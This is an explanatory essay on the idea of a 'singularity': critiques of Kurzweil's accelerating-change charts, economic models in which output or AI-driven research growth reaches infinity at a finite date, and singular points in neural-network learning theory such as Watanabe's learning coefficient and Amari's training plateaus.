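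The technology writer Kevin Kelly concluded in *The Singularity Is Always Near* that people at any time in history could have believed a singularity was close. He illustrated this with a series of graphs by Philip Winston, in which a curve looks vertical at its end. When Winston extends the curve by ten years, the same stretch looks flat and the new end looks vertical.

The argument does not apply exactly to a double exponential, whose growth rate changes over time. But the change is gradual. On Kurzweil's fitted curve, the doubling time falls from 1.2 years in 2000 to 8 months in 2045, with no sharp bend in between.

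In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil conceded that an exponential curve looks the same at every point but said that its effects vary. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 to 80,000 nodes, only a few thousand scientists cared. When the internet later grew by the same factor, from 10 million to 80 million nodes, it changed the world.

This is a good answer. If a fire doubles in size every minute, its growth curve has no knee, but it still fills the room at a definite minute. However, that minute depends on the size of the room, which we cannot learn from the curve. To justify 2045, Kurzweil has to show what happens to human life at a given level of computing power, and his graphs are not evidence about that.

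### S-curves and how high they go

Modis's main objection is that exponential growth in nature is always the early part of an S-curve. The standard S-curve is the logistic,

X = M / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀))),

where M is the ceiling, t₀ is the time when growth is halfway there, and k determines the steepness. Early on, X is almost exactly exponential. When it has reached a fraction p of the ceiling, the corresponding exponential is higher by a fraction p/(1 − p). This is only 1% when p is about 0.01, but 15% when p is 0.13.

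Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, uses this to estimate how much growth remains. He defines the knee as the stage at which a process that still looks exponential begins to affect society seriously. He argues that a process below about a tenth of its ceiling cannot have that effect, and that one above 13% no longer looks exponential. In his examples, the knee came at 7% of the ceiling for American oil production, about 8% for world population and 12.5% for Moore's law. So if technology is at the knee now, as Kurzweil claims, it should grow only another 7 to 14 times, far less than a billion times.

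Kurzweil had already accepted that every paradigm is an S-curve and that growth must eventually stop. He thinks new paradigms will keep replacing old ones and that the limits set by matter and energy are more than a century away. Modis answers in *There will be no singularity extended* (2011) that slow periods separate successive S-curves. He adds that a series of small S-curves traces a larger one, which also levels off.

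Modis is surely right that no physical quantity grows exponentially forever, but his estimates of the ceilings are not reliable. In 2012 he expected at most another eightfold increase in transistors per processor. The Intel chip he used as his latest example has about 3 billion, so the ceiling should have been below 25 billion. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip has 80 billion. This problem is common with S-curves because, while growth is still nearly exponential, curves with very different ceilings fit the data almost equally well. The data therefore cannot show whether the ceiling is ten times higher or a billion times higher.

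His rule about the knee is also doubtful, because a technology's effect on society need not depend on how close the technology is to its limits. Cars, for example, transformed cities at speeds far below what engineers could eventually achieve.

### Counting down to the Singularity

"Countdown to Singularity" is one of the most widely reproduced charts in the 2005 book. Its milestones run from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each one happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them is a factor of ten, and the points lie close to a straight line. Kurzweil presents this as evidence that biological evolution and technology form one continuously accelerating process.

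The line means that each gap between events is about half the time from the earlier event to the present. Life began about four billion years ago, and complex cells followed two billion years later. The personal computer appeared about 30 years before the book, and the World Wide Web followed 14 years after the personal computer.

This isn't exponential growth, because if each gap is half the remaining time, infinitely many milestones fit in before the present, as with the hyperbolic doublings in the first section. Drum extended the line to August 2005 and found that major inventions should have been arriving about a week apart. The time between paradigm shifts also can't have halved every decade throughout history. If it had, a shift in the year 1000 would have taken about 10³⁰ times as long as one in 2000, but Kurzweil says that a shift then took a century or two.

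Kurzweil replied to both Drum and Kelly that extending a line on these axes is invalid. He said the chart shows only that change accelerated in the past, and that a forecast needs a chart with an ordinary time axis, such as the one he had made of how quickly people adopted the telephone, television and mobile phone. His reply is correct, but it means that the chart does not show a future event approaching. Its axis ends at the present because Kurzweil measured time backwards from the present, and a version drawn in 1800 would have ended in 1800.

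Kelly thinks that Benjamin Franklin would have got the same straight line in 1800, because the line depends on how people choose milestones. If they remember about three important events from the last hundred years, three more from the last thousand and three more from the last ten thousand, they will get roughly this line whether or not change is accelerating. Recent events seem more numerous and more distinct than ancient ones.

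Critics have also questioned Kurzweil's own choices. The biologist PZ Myers pointed out that the ancestry of cows has similar divisions to that of primates, so one could draw a similar countdown ending with cows. World of Weird Things' *Ray Kurzweil’s exponential mythology* (2009) asks why aircraft, nuclear weapons and the Moon landings are missing. Adding them would shorten the mid-twentieth-century gaps but not the later ones, so recent change would look less like acceleration.

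Kurzweil anticipated this objection in the book by plotting 15 lists of key events, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The line became thicker but kept its direction. Modis, who had collected the lists, wrote that they were much weaker evidence than they looked. One was an average of 13 of the others. Another consisted of Modis's own guesses, and he had supplied all the dates for a third. Only Sagan's list covered the whole period with its own dates. Even 15 independent lists would not have removed the bias towards recent events, because all the compilers might share it.

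Modis made forecasts from the same milestones. The exponential trend implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, whereas an S-curve put the next one in about 2033. Modis reports in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none of the three milestones implied by the exponential trend appeared. But he decided what counted as a milestone, and someone else might have accepted the smartphone or deep learning.

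### Forecasting past the horizon

Vinge thought forecasts would fail once superhuman minds existed. Kurzweil quotes him with approval but makes detailed predictions about life after 2045. In his first book, published around 1990, Kurzweil had found it difficult to look beyond such an event. By 2001 he believed that humans could think abstractly enough to make "meaningful statements" about it.

Kurzweil predicts that microscopic robots in the bloodstream will reverse ageing and extend people's intelligence, and that people will live largely in virtual worlds, where they can change bodies. He also predicts that by 2100 the machine part of civilisation's intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times as powerful as unaided human intelligence, and that it will then spread through the universe as fast as possible.

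Only a few of these forecasts come from his curves. The fitted formula gives the cost of computing in 2059 as easily as in 1950, so the model he uses to date the Singularity still works for the years after it. This is almost the opposite of Vinge's singularity, where a simple model fails. But the formula includes nothing about what people or machines will want, which Vinge considered the most obscure part of the future.

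Kurzweil fills this gap by claiming that the new minds will be human. He expects people to merge with their machines, and machine intelligence to have "great respect" for its biological heritage. If so, much of what we know about people would still apply. But he also says that biological intelligence is effectively fixed while the machine part at least doubles every year. A mind that starts out half biological would then be more than 99.9% machine after ten years. Kurzweil does not explain why the small biological part should still determine the mind's values.

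## Growth models that reach infinity at a finite date, 1993 to 2026

Kurzweil rejected an equation in which knowledge becomes infinite, but other writers kept such equations and asked what they could mean. Since 1993, economists have derived growth like that in von Foerster's doomsday equation from fairly standard assumptions, compared it with thousands of years of data, and worked out the conditions under which machines that do research would produce it. In much of this work, "singularity" again has its mathematical meaning.

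### How soon a rising growth rate reaches infinity

If the percentage growth rate g of a quantity x is proportional to x^ε, each doubling of x multiplies g by 2^ε. Growth is exponential when ε is 0 and takes the simplest hyperbolic form, described in the first section, when ε is 1.

The easiest way to find the date of the blow-up is to look at the growth rate. If x grows at the rate g, then x^ε grows at the rate εg, and so does g itself. This means that

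g′ = εg²,

which is the equation for hyperbolic growth with ε in place of k. From a starting rate g₀, the growth rate therefore reaches infinity, and x with it, after a time

1/(εg₀).

The table shows what this means for a quantity that starts by growing at 3% a year.

| ε | Years until blow-up | Each doubling is shorter by | Growth in x before its rate reaches 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 50% | 2 times |
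| 0.5 | 67 | 29% | 4 times |
| 0.1 | 333 | 7% | 1,024 times |
| 0 | never | 0% | the rate stays at 3% |

If ε is 0.1, the growth rate rises only from 3% to about 3.5% in the first 50 years. An economist could hardly distinguish this from constant growth, because wars and recessions change the rate by more. So recent growth figures cannot show whether there is a distant singularity. That would require either much longer records or a theory of why growth should speed up.

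### Why more people might mean faster growth

Von Foerster and his colleagues had assumed that larger populations grow faster. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derived this from two older ideas. The first is Thomas Malthus's view that better technology leads to more people rather than richer ones, because population rises until people are as poor as before. The second is that any number of people can use the same idea. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people make twice as many inventions, and everyone benefits from all of them.

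The first idea makes the growth rate of population proportional to the growth rate of technology, which the second makes proportional to population. The growth rate of population is therefore proportional to population itself, so ε is 1.

Kremer's estimates go back to one million BC. The last column of the table shows the growth rate divided by the population. This ratio would be constant if ε were exactly 1.

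| Year | Population (millions) | Annual growth that followed | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 1.1% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.33% |
| 1650 | 545 | 0.23% | 0.41% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.51% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.67% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 0.41% |

From AD 1 onwards, the last column stays within a factor of about two, while the population increases 26-fold. But this selection makes the theory look better than it should, because it leaves out the centuries when the population didn't grow. Kremer's figures show no growth in the thirteenth century, during the Mongol invasions, and a decline in the fourteenth, during the Black Death.

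The doomsday fit was weak evidence that larger populations caused faster growth, so Kremer also compared societies that had no technological contact. Those with larger initial populations grew faster in both technology and population. This is better evidence because it compares different places over the same period, but there were only a handful of such societies, and they differed in much more than population size.

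Kremer's fuller model also explains why population growth stopped accelerating. Population takes time to respond to better technology, so when technology improves quickly, incomes rise. At high incomes people have fewer children, and population growth falls. The Malthusian link between higher income and faster population growth therefore ends before any quantity in the model becomes infinite.

The economist Charles Jones pointed out that technological progress did not accelerate after the Second World War, although the population kept rising. He suggested that the technology added each year is proportional to pA^φ, where p is population, A is the level of technology, and φ describes how existing knowledge affects further discovery. If φ is 1, a fixed number of people produce constant percentage growth in technology. If φ is less than 1, maintaining that growth rate takes more and more people.

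This change barely affects Kremer's account of the distant past. If land receives a third of income, which he suggests is a generous estimate, ε becomes 1 − (1 − φ)/3. That is still 2/3 when φ is 0, and positive for any φ above −2. The singularity therefore remains even if discovery becomes much harder, as long as better technology keeps producing more researchers. People in rich countries no longer respond to prosperity by having more children, but a prosperous economy can build more machines. Economists therefore returned to these equations when they began to think about AI.

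### Fitting the curve to history

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, tried to estimate the date of the singularity from 2,000 years of population data, estimates of world output, and stock market indices. Ordinary hyperbolic curves did not determine the date well. Dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 all fit the population data reasonably well, and when they did not fix the date in advance, the best fit was 2078.

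They then added oscillations that become shorter as the date approaches, a pattern they had previously reported finding in the run-up to stock market crashes. The best fit to the population data then gave 2056. They repeated the calculation on eight versions of the data, adding or removing points at either end, and seven of these gave 2052, give or take ten years. The Dow Jones index, extended back to 1790, gave 2053.

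The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the formula with oscillations has seven adjustable constants, and only three of the population figures are for dates before 1500. The version of the data that disagreed stopped in 1970, when population growth was fastest. For the Dow, most of the fits were also discarded because some constants fell outside the ranges considered reasonable. The fitted curve put the Dow at 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018 to 2020, but the index ended 2020 at about 30,600.

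Johansen and Sornette interpreted the singularity as a change of regime, not an infinite population. They expected friction and the finite size of the Earth to smooth it out, and thought that the fall in population growth since 1970 might be its beginning, 80 years before the predicted date. This makes the theory hard to refute, because faster growth would count as evidence that the singularity was coming and slower growth as evidence that it had begun.

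Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) uses gross world product, the value of everything people produce in a year, because he considered it a better indicator of the capacity to innovate than population. His series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC (4 million people at $400 each) to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. The early figures depend largely on population estimates by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, which Kremer also used. McEvedy and Jones said that they had "not often" simply made up numbers.

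Most earlier studies had fitted a smooth curve. Roodman added random shocks, such as plagues and lucky inventions, whose effects carry forward into later years. He hoped this would make infinity possible but not inevitable. He fitted the model to the data and simulated 10,000 alternative histories. When the simulations started in 10,000 BC, output reached infinity by 1527 in half of them. When they started in 2019, the median date was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the chance that output would never reach infinity was 1 in 10⁶⁹.

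That last number means very little because it accounts for random events and for errors in the fitted constants, but not for the possibility that the model has the wrong form, which is by far the most likely reason for the forecast to fail.

Roodman also tested the model by fitting it only to data before a given year and comparing its forecast with the output that followed. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was higher than in more than 90%. At all four dates tested since 1990, output was low relative to the simulations. The industrial revolution was therefore more sudden than the model predicted, and recent growth has been slower.

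We can check the second point with the formula 1/(εg₀). Roodman's smooth curve reaches $500 trillion ten years before the singularity and $30.7 quadrillion one year before, so ε is about 0.56. A singularity 28 years after 2019 would then require growth of about 6% a year in 2019, but output had taken 19 years to double, which is about 3.7% a year. Starting from this rate, the same ε gives a singularity in about 2067. A delay of twenty years is small on a scale of 12,000 years but large for a forecast of this century.

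Roodman argues that his curve has a basis in theory as well as fitting the data, because it is a special case of ordinary economic models. In Robert Solow's standard model from the 1950s, people invest part of their output in factories and skills, but technology improves at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. Growth then settles at a steady percentage. If people can also invest in technology, the system becomes unstable. Doubling the number of workers and machines doubles output, and doubling technology as well quadruples it, which leaves more to invest in the next round. Solow therefore avoided the infinity by assuming, without giving a reason, that investment in research has no effect on the rate of progress.

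### Computers that speed up their own improvement

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote a simple model of this feedback for computers. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, let W be the world's knowledge and V the speed of computers. He assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies speed, so that V = exp(W). As long as people do all the research at a steady pace, W rises in a straight line and V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers contribute in proportion to their speed, W′ = 1 + V, and

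V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1),

where t is negative and the singularity is at t = 0.

One unit of time here is how long Moore's law takes to multiply speed by about 2.7, which is 2.9 years if speed doubles every two years. The curve is still within 1% of an ordinary exponential fourteen years before the singularity. It is 58% higher than the exponential 2.9 years before, and ten times as high three and a half months before. If Moravec's equations were right, records of computer speed would give very little warning of the singularity.

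Moravec thought V = exp(W) was "surely too optimistic", because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete instead of multiplying their effect, so he tried weaker assumptions. If V equals W, growth is exponential. If each computer's speed and the number of computers both rise in proportion to knowledge, V equals W², and W follows the tangent function, which becomes infinite at t = π/2. He was surprised that such a modest assumption still produced a singularity.

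Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked for the boundary between growth that stays finite and growth that does not. The equation x′ = x(1 + ln x), which has the same form as Kurzweil's, gives a double exponential. Squaring the bracket makes x infinite at t = 1. Any power of the bracket above 1 also gives a singularity, though perhaps a distant one. In general, if x′ = f(x), the time x takes to reach infinity is the area under the graph of 1/f(x) from the starting value onwards, so there is a singularity only if that area is finite. Two functions f can be almost equal over the whole observed range of x even if only one of them gives a singularity.

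*Re: Hans Moravec* contains two objections from readers on a mailing list. Hal Finney doubted that knowledge would keep growing in proportion to computing power, because returns diminish and coordinating more and more computers and people is difficult. The person who replied to him objected that such exercises were attempts to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth. This was fair, but economists who studied growth mostly treated explosive growth as a curiosity at the time.

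### Two kinds of economic singularity

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, distinguishes two kinds of growth explosion. In Type I, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In Type II, output becomes infinite at a finite date, so only Type II is a finite-time singularity. Trammell and Korinek's survey, *Economic growth under transformative AI*, adopts the same distinction.

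Aghion and his colleagues correctly classify Kurzweil's forecast as Type I. They also suggest that Vinge was predicting Type II, but Vinge said in 1998 that his singularity did not require anything to become infinite.

A Type I explosion happens in their model if machines do all the work of producing goods and technology keeps improving at a constant rate. Output is then AK, where K is the number of machines and A is how much each one produces. Suppose that A improves by 2% a year, people invest a fifth of output, 5% of machines wear out each year, and each machine initially produces 30% of its own value a year. Output grows by 2 + 6 − 5 = 3% a year at first. After 35 years A has doubled, and output grows by 2 + 12 − 5 = 9% a year. After 70 years it grows by 21% a year. Growth keeps accelerating, but output remains finite at every date.

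For a Type II explosion, machines have to do the research. Aghion and colleagues write the rate of discovery as

A′ = KA^φ,

where φ has the same meaning as before and K takes the place of researchers. Better technology increases output, part of the output pays for more machines, and the machines improve technology. If people still produce the goods, and their number is constant, this leads to a singularity when φ is greater than 0. The growth rate of technology then rises at least as fast as A^(φ/2), so ε is in effect φ/2. If φ is 0 there is no singularity, and if it is negative, growth slows down.

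Even when the condition holds, the singularity can still be centuries away. If ε is 0.1 and technology initially grows at 2% a year after automation, it reaches infinity in 500 years. If automation immediately raises growth to 20%, it takes 50 years. The date therefore depends as much on the initial jump in the rate of research as on the feedback that follows.

Machines need not do everything. Suppose that they do a fraction α of the tasks in producing goods and a fraction β of those in research, and that σ describes how strongly technology affects output. In the version of the model where tasks can replace one another fairly easily, there is a singularity if

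(σ/(1 − α)) × (β/(1 − φ)) > 1.

If α, β and φ are all one half, this requires only that σ be greater than one half.

The formula also shows that φ matters less than the simpler case suggests. If σ is 1 and machines do 90% of the tasks in both goods production and research, the left-hand side is 9/(1 − φ), so there is a singularity for any φ above −8. Even if ideas became much harder to find, the economy would still reach a singularity by building more machines to look for them.

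### What could stop the explosion

The result for partly automated economies depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. The formula assumes an elasticity of 1. If the elasticity is lower, every task is essential, and the slowest task limits the whole process. Aghion and colleagues consider an elasticity below 1 the natural case for research, because with an elasticity above 1, ordinary investment would already have produced an explosion without any AI.

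For example, suppose the elasticity is one half and machines do 90% of research tasks infinitely fast. Human researchers all move to the remaining 10%, and research becomes 100 times faster, but no more. If machines do 99% of the tasks, it becomes 10,000 times faster. A one-off gain of this kind, however large, does not produce an explosion. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, and φ is below 1, growth eventually settles at a constant percentage rate.

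Complete automation removes the human bottleneck but leaves others. For example, good ideas may run out, like fish in a pond. A machine can hold more knowledge than a person and so reach the frontier of a subject faster, but Aghion and colleagues write that AI "wouldn't change what is in the pond".

Some essential physical processes may also improve slowly. Computers became about 10¹¹ times faster between the Second World War and 2016, while power stations became only modestly more efficient and are approaching thermodynamic limits. If both are essential, growth depends mainly on the power stations. Even an AI with infinite intelligence would not make output infinite unless it could find ways around such limits. Aghion and colleagues point out that the progress in computing had not raised the economy's growth rate.

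The fourth obstacle is economic. If each invention displaces the last almost at once, inventors have no time to profit from their work. If part of the research still needs people, nobody will then pay them to do it, and innovation tapers off.

### Nordhaus's seven tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus tried to find out whether a growth explosion had begun. In his model, too, the outcome depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs. If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, information technology takes over the economy and growth accelerates. If not, the economy soon has more computing than it can use, and further improvements hardly matter.

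Nordhaus defines the singularity as the time when growth passes 20% a year. In his simulation, the elasticity of substitution is 1.25 and information technology improves by 10% a year. Growth stays moderate for decades, then becomes extremely rapid after about 70 years. Wages also rise extremely fast, even though almost all income goes to the owners of capital. This is a Type I explosion in Aghion and colleagues' terms, since growth stays finite at every date.

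He derived seven signs of an approaching singularity and looked for them in American data.

| Sign | What the data showed | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts to goods whose prices fall fastest | a slight shift the other way | no |
| Productivity growth rises | 1.3% a year on average from 1949 to 2014, declining slightly | no |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | yes |
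| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster relative to wages | 1.5% a year in the 1990s, then 0.5% | no |
| Capital grows much faster than output | it grew more slowly | no |
| Information makes up a rising share of capital | software, research and similar assets rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | yes |
| Wages grow faster | 2.0% a year in the 1990s, then 1.1% | no |

In the simulation, rapid growth begins when capital receives about 80% of income. Nordhaus extended the trend in capital's share and found that it would reach this level in about 2100, give or take 20 years. The trend in information capital implied a wait of more than a century. He added that nobody fully understands why capital's share has risen, and that housing may account for much of the rise.

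Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, had argued that official statistics miss much of what computers contribute, for example because many apps are free. Nordhaus estimated the value of the time Americans spend on the internet for personal purposes and concluded that leaving it out had lowered measured productivity growth by about 0.04 percentage points a year, which is far too little to hide an explosion in growth.

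The tests are good evidence that no singularity was under way in about 2012, but much weaker evidence about what comes later. Nordhaus estimated how easily earlier information technology replaced other inputs, and most of that technology could calculate and store records but could not do research or run a factory. The main question is whether AI is a closer substitute for people, and there is no way to tell from data that predate AI. Nordhaus meant the tests to be repeated over time to track whether a singularity was approaching. A journal published a version of the paper in 2021.

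He was also less worried than Aghion and colleagues about physical limits. ENIAC, an early electronic computer, used about 55 watts for each operation per second, whereas a desktop computer in 2015 used about 75 watts for 10¹³ operations per second. If other processes could save materials and energy at a similar rate, resources would not stop growth for a long time. But computing is the most favourable example he could have chosen, and power stations are among the least favourable.

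### Forecasts in which doublings get shorter

Forecasters can build a singularity into a prediction about AI without writing down a growth equation. Suppose a measure of AI capability doubles in 4 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The intervals of 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on add up to 4/0.1 = 40 months, so the measure doubles infinitely many times within 40 months. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 1/0.9, so this is the power law from the start of this section with ε at about 0.15.

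The table compares such a forecast with one in which every doubling takes 4 months.

| Increase in capability | Constant doubling time | Doublings 10% shorter each time |
|---|---|---|
| About a thousandfold | 40 months | 26 months |
| About a millionfold | 80 months | 35 months |
| About a billionfold | 120 months | 38 months |

In the last column, the level of capability an AI must reach hardly affects the date. A forecaster who underestimates it by a factor of a thousand may be wrong by only three months. The date depends almost entirely on the assumption that each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, so the forecast is less robust than it can look. If each doubling is 5% shorter, the total is 80 months, and if each is 20% shorter, it is 20 months.

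The assumption can be checked against past data, because it implies that earlier doublings took longer. The doubling ten steps earlier would have taken about 11.5 months. But distinguishing this pattern from a single change of pace takes many doublings. If the doubling time falls from eight months to four and then stays there, growth is still exponential and has no singularity, although extrapolating from the two most recent measurements would predict one.

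If forecasters measure capability by the length of task an AI has an even chance of finishing, the measure can also become infinite without the AI's intelligence doing so. Suppose an AI makes fatal mistakes at random, on average once every ten hours of work. It has an even chance of finishing a task that takes 6.9 hours. If mistakes become ten times rarer, that length rises to 69 hours, and if they stop entirely, it has no limit. The measure can therefore reach infinity on a definite date if the error rate falls to zero, even though the AI has only become more reliable.

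### What an infinity in a model means

Economic output cannot become infinite, so any model in which it does must fail before the date of the singularity, as the doomsday formula did.

These equations can reach infinity partly because they treat progress as continuous, with each discovery affecting the next at once. In Roodman's simplest example, an economy starts with one unit of every input, including technology, and its investments take a generation to produce results. Output in successive generations is 1, 4, 36 and 1,764. It never becomes infinite, although after five generations it is about ten trillion times its starting value. If the same feedback is continuous, output becomes infinite at the end of the first generation. Delays therefore remove the singularity but do not necessarily prevent explosive growth.

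Limits on natural resources could prevent output from reaching infinity. When Roodman added a stock of resources that production uses up, output in his simulation shot up and then collapsed. He does not treat this as a forecast, because people might change their behavior in response, which the model does not allow for. He concludes that the infinities indicate instability, and that the economy could "spike or plunge" or do both. This seems reasonable if the feedback between output and technology remains strong, but Kremer's model shows that feedback lasting thousands of years can weaken within a few generations.

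For most practical purposes, the important date is when growth becomes explosive, which comes before the singularity. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year. On Roodman's curve, growth passes this level between six and seven years before output becomes infinite. The curve therefore gives reason to expect explosive growth only if it stays accurate until then, but it does not have to stay accurate all the way to the singularity.

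## Singular points inside neural networks

Researchers who study how neural networks learn use "singularity" for certain points in the space of a network's settings. Near such a point, some changes to the settings have no effect on the network's output. This failure is called degeneracy, and it doesn't involve anything becoming infinite. This use of the word came from algebraic geometry by way of statistics and is unrelated to Vinge's.

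### A network with two parameters

A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the outputs match a set of examples. Large networks have billions of parameters, but two are enough to produce a singularity:

f(x) = a tanh(bx).

The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1 and is nearly equal to its input when the input is small. Suppose the inputs x follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the correct output is zero plus random noise, also with standard deviation 1. The network fits perfectly if either a or b is 0, whatever the other is, so the perfect fits form two lines that cross at the origin. The crossing is a node, one of the singular points of curves described in the first section.

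Statisticians use the Fisher information matrix to measure how easily data can distinguish neighbouring settings. The derivatives of f with respect to a and b are tanh(bx) and ax/cosh²(bx), and for this network the matrix's entries are averages of products of these derivatives. The matrix has rank two away from the two lines. Its rank falls to one on either line, where one derivative is zero for every x, and to zero at the crossing, where both are. The matrix is therefore singular at every perfect fit, not just at the crossing.

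Statisticians call a model regular if different parameters always give different predictions and the Fisher matrix is invertible everywhere. All other models are singular. Larger networks are singular because different parameters can give the same predictions. If a unit's output weights are all zero, its other parameters can take any value without changing the predictions. If two units compute the same thing, only the sum of their output weights matters. In both cases a smaller network could make the same predictions, and *Algebra Unveils Deep Learning* (2025) notes that singularities frequently correspond to such subnetworks. *Singularities in Learning Theory* (Watanabe, 2006) lists many other singular models, including hidden Markov models and mixtures of normal distributions.

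### Why singular models pay a smaller penalty

Extra parameters let a model fit noise, so statisticians penalise them when they compare models. In the Bayesian approach, they begin with a prior distribution over the parameters and calculate how probable the model as a whole made the observed data. The negative logarithm of this probability is the free energy, and a lower value is better. For a regular model with d parameters and n examples, it is approximately

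nL + (d/2) log n,

where L is the average loss (the measure of error) at the best fit. Each parameter therefore costs half of log n. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, uses this formula.

The penalty depends on how much of the parameter space fits well. After n examples, parameter settings whose average loss is within about 1/n of the minimum are hard to tell apart from the best one. The penalty is roughly the negative logarithm of the share of the prior on these settings. In a regular model, the loss rises quadratically in all d directions, so the region where the loss is within ε of the minimum has a width proportional to √ε and a volume proportional to ε^(d/2). With ε = 1/n, the penalty is about (d/2) log n.

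In the two-parameter network, the extra loss near the crossing is proportional to a²b². The settings where a²b² is less than ε form a cross, and they occupy a share

√ε × (1 + ½ log(1/ε))

of the square in which a and b lie between −1 and 1. If ε is a millionth, this is 0.79% of the square. If the loss were a² + b², as in a regular model, the settings would form a disc that occupies about 0.00008%, ten thousand times less.

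The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe worked out the general case. Watanabe (1999), in *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation*, proved that the penalty for a singular model is

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

plus a term that stays bounded. The number λ is called the learning coefficient and m the multiplicity. For small ε, the volume of good settings is proportional to ε^λ × (log(1/ε))^(m−1). In a regular model λ is d/2 and m is 1. In the example λ is 1/2 and m is 2.

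With a million examples, log n is 13.8 and log log n is 2.6. BIC gives a penalty of 13.8 for two parameters, whereas Watanabe's formula gives 6.9 − 2.6 = 4.3. Because of this difference of 9.5, BIC underestimates the probability of the data under this model by a factor of about 14,000, apart from a constant factor that both formulas ignore.

The crossing itself accounts for only 2.6 of the 9.5 difference, through the log log term. The rest is also present at any other point on the two lines. Only movement away from the line changes the output there, so λ is still 1/2, but m is 1.

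Watanabe's method uses poles and analytic continuation, both described in the first section. He averages the extra loss raised to a complex power z over the prior. For a²b² on the square, this gives 1/(2z + 1)². The average is finite only where the real part of z is greater than −1/2, but continuation extends the function to the rest of the plane, with a pole of order 2 at −1/2. In general, the pole furthest to the right is at −λ, and m is its order. For more complicated models, mathematicians first change coordinates until the loss is a product of powers, like a²b². Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that this is always possible for the functions concerned. Algebraic geometers call each step a blow-up, though nothing in it grows without limit.

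The learning coefficient also describes how well Bayesian predictions work on new data. If the model can represent the truth exactly, their expected error is about λ/n, compared with d/(2n) for a regular model (Watanabe 2006). The advantage over a regular model depends on the prior. Jeffreys' prior, often chosen because it does not depend on the parameterization, is zero at singularities. Watanabe (2024) notes in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* that λ is at least d/2 with this prior, so the advantage disappears.

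### Singular regions slow training down

Shun-ichi Amari, another Japanese mathematician, and his colleagues studied how singularities affect training. Most training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities* (2017) cites analyses of small networks by Amari's group in 2006 and Wei's in 2008, in which learning slows down near two kinds of singularity. The first kind occurs when a unit has no effect, and the second when two units do the same thing. During the slowdown, called a plateau, the loss stays almost level for a long time before it falls.

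A simplified version of the example, with bx in place of tanh(bx), shows how a plateau arises. If the correct output is x, the network has to learn that ab = 1. In continuous time, gradient descent follows

a′ = b(1 − ab), b′ = a(1 − ab).

If a and b both start at 0.001, ab takes 6.9 units of time to reach one half, and the loss hardly changes for most of that time. If they start at 0.000001, it takes 13.8 units. These are the same numbers as for Maxwell's balanced rock, because in both cases a small displacement grows exponentially. The crossing is a saddle in Poincaré's classification. If a and b start equal in size but opposite in sign, both shrink towards zero and the network never learns.

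In larger networks the singular points form whole regions, which can attract training in some places and repel it in others. According to *A Geometric Modeling of Occam's Razor in Deep Learning* (2019), Amari and colleagues showed in 2018 that training can move into the attracting part of such a region, stay there for a long time and then escape through the repelling part.

Amari's remedy, natural gradient descent, multiplies each step by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, which makes the steps longer in directions where the output barely changes. At a singularity this inverse becomes infinite, as does the inverse matrix used to control a robot arm when the arm is fully stretched. *Dynamics of learning in multilayer perceptrons near singularities* handles this difficulty in its analysis and finds that the method reaches the right parameters quickly, whereas ordinary gradient descent progresses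 unsteadily. But the Fisher matrix of a network with a million parameters has a trillion entries, so engineers can only approximate it. Another remedy is to add skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it to later layers.

Amari's work addresses how long training takes to leave a singular region, and Watanabe's how much data is needed to justify leaving it. They might seem to disagree about whether singularities are harmful because they answer different questions about the same regions.

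### How to estimate λ in a real network

Mathematicians have calculated λ exactly for only a few kinds of network. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, defined a version of λ for the neighbourhood of a single trained network and a way to estimate it. Starting from the trained parameters, a computer takes a random walk. Each step follows the gradient on a small batch of examples, adds random noise and pulls the parameters back towards the starting point. The estimate is

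(n/log n) × (average loss during the walk − loss at the start).

A direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds 1/2 to the estimate, a direction in which it rises as the fourth power adds 1/4, and a direction in which it stays constant adds nothing. The estimate is therefore roughly half the number of parameters the network effectively uses.

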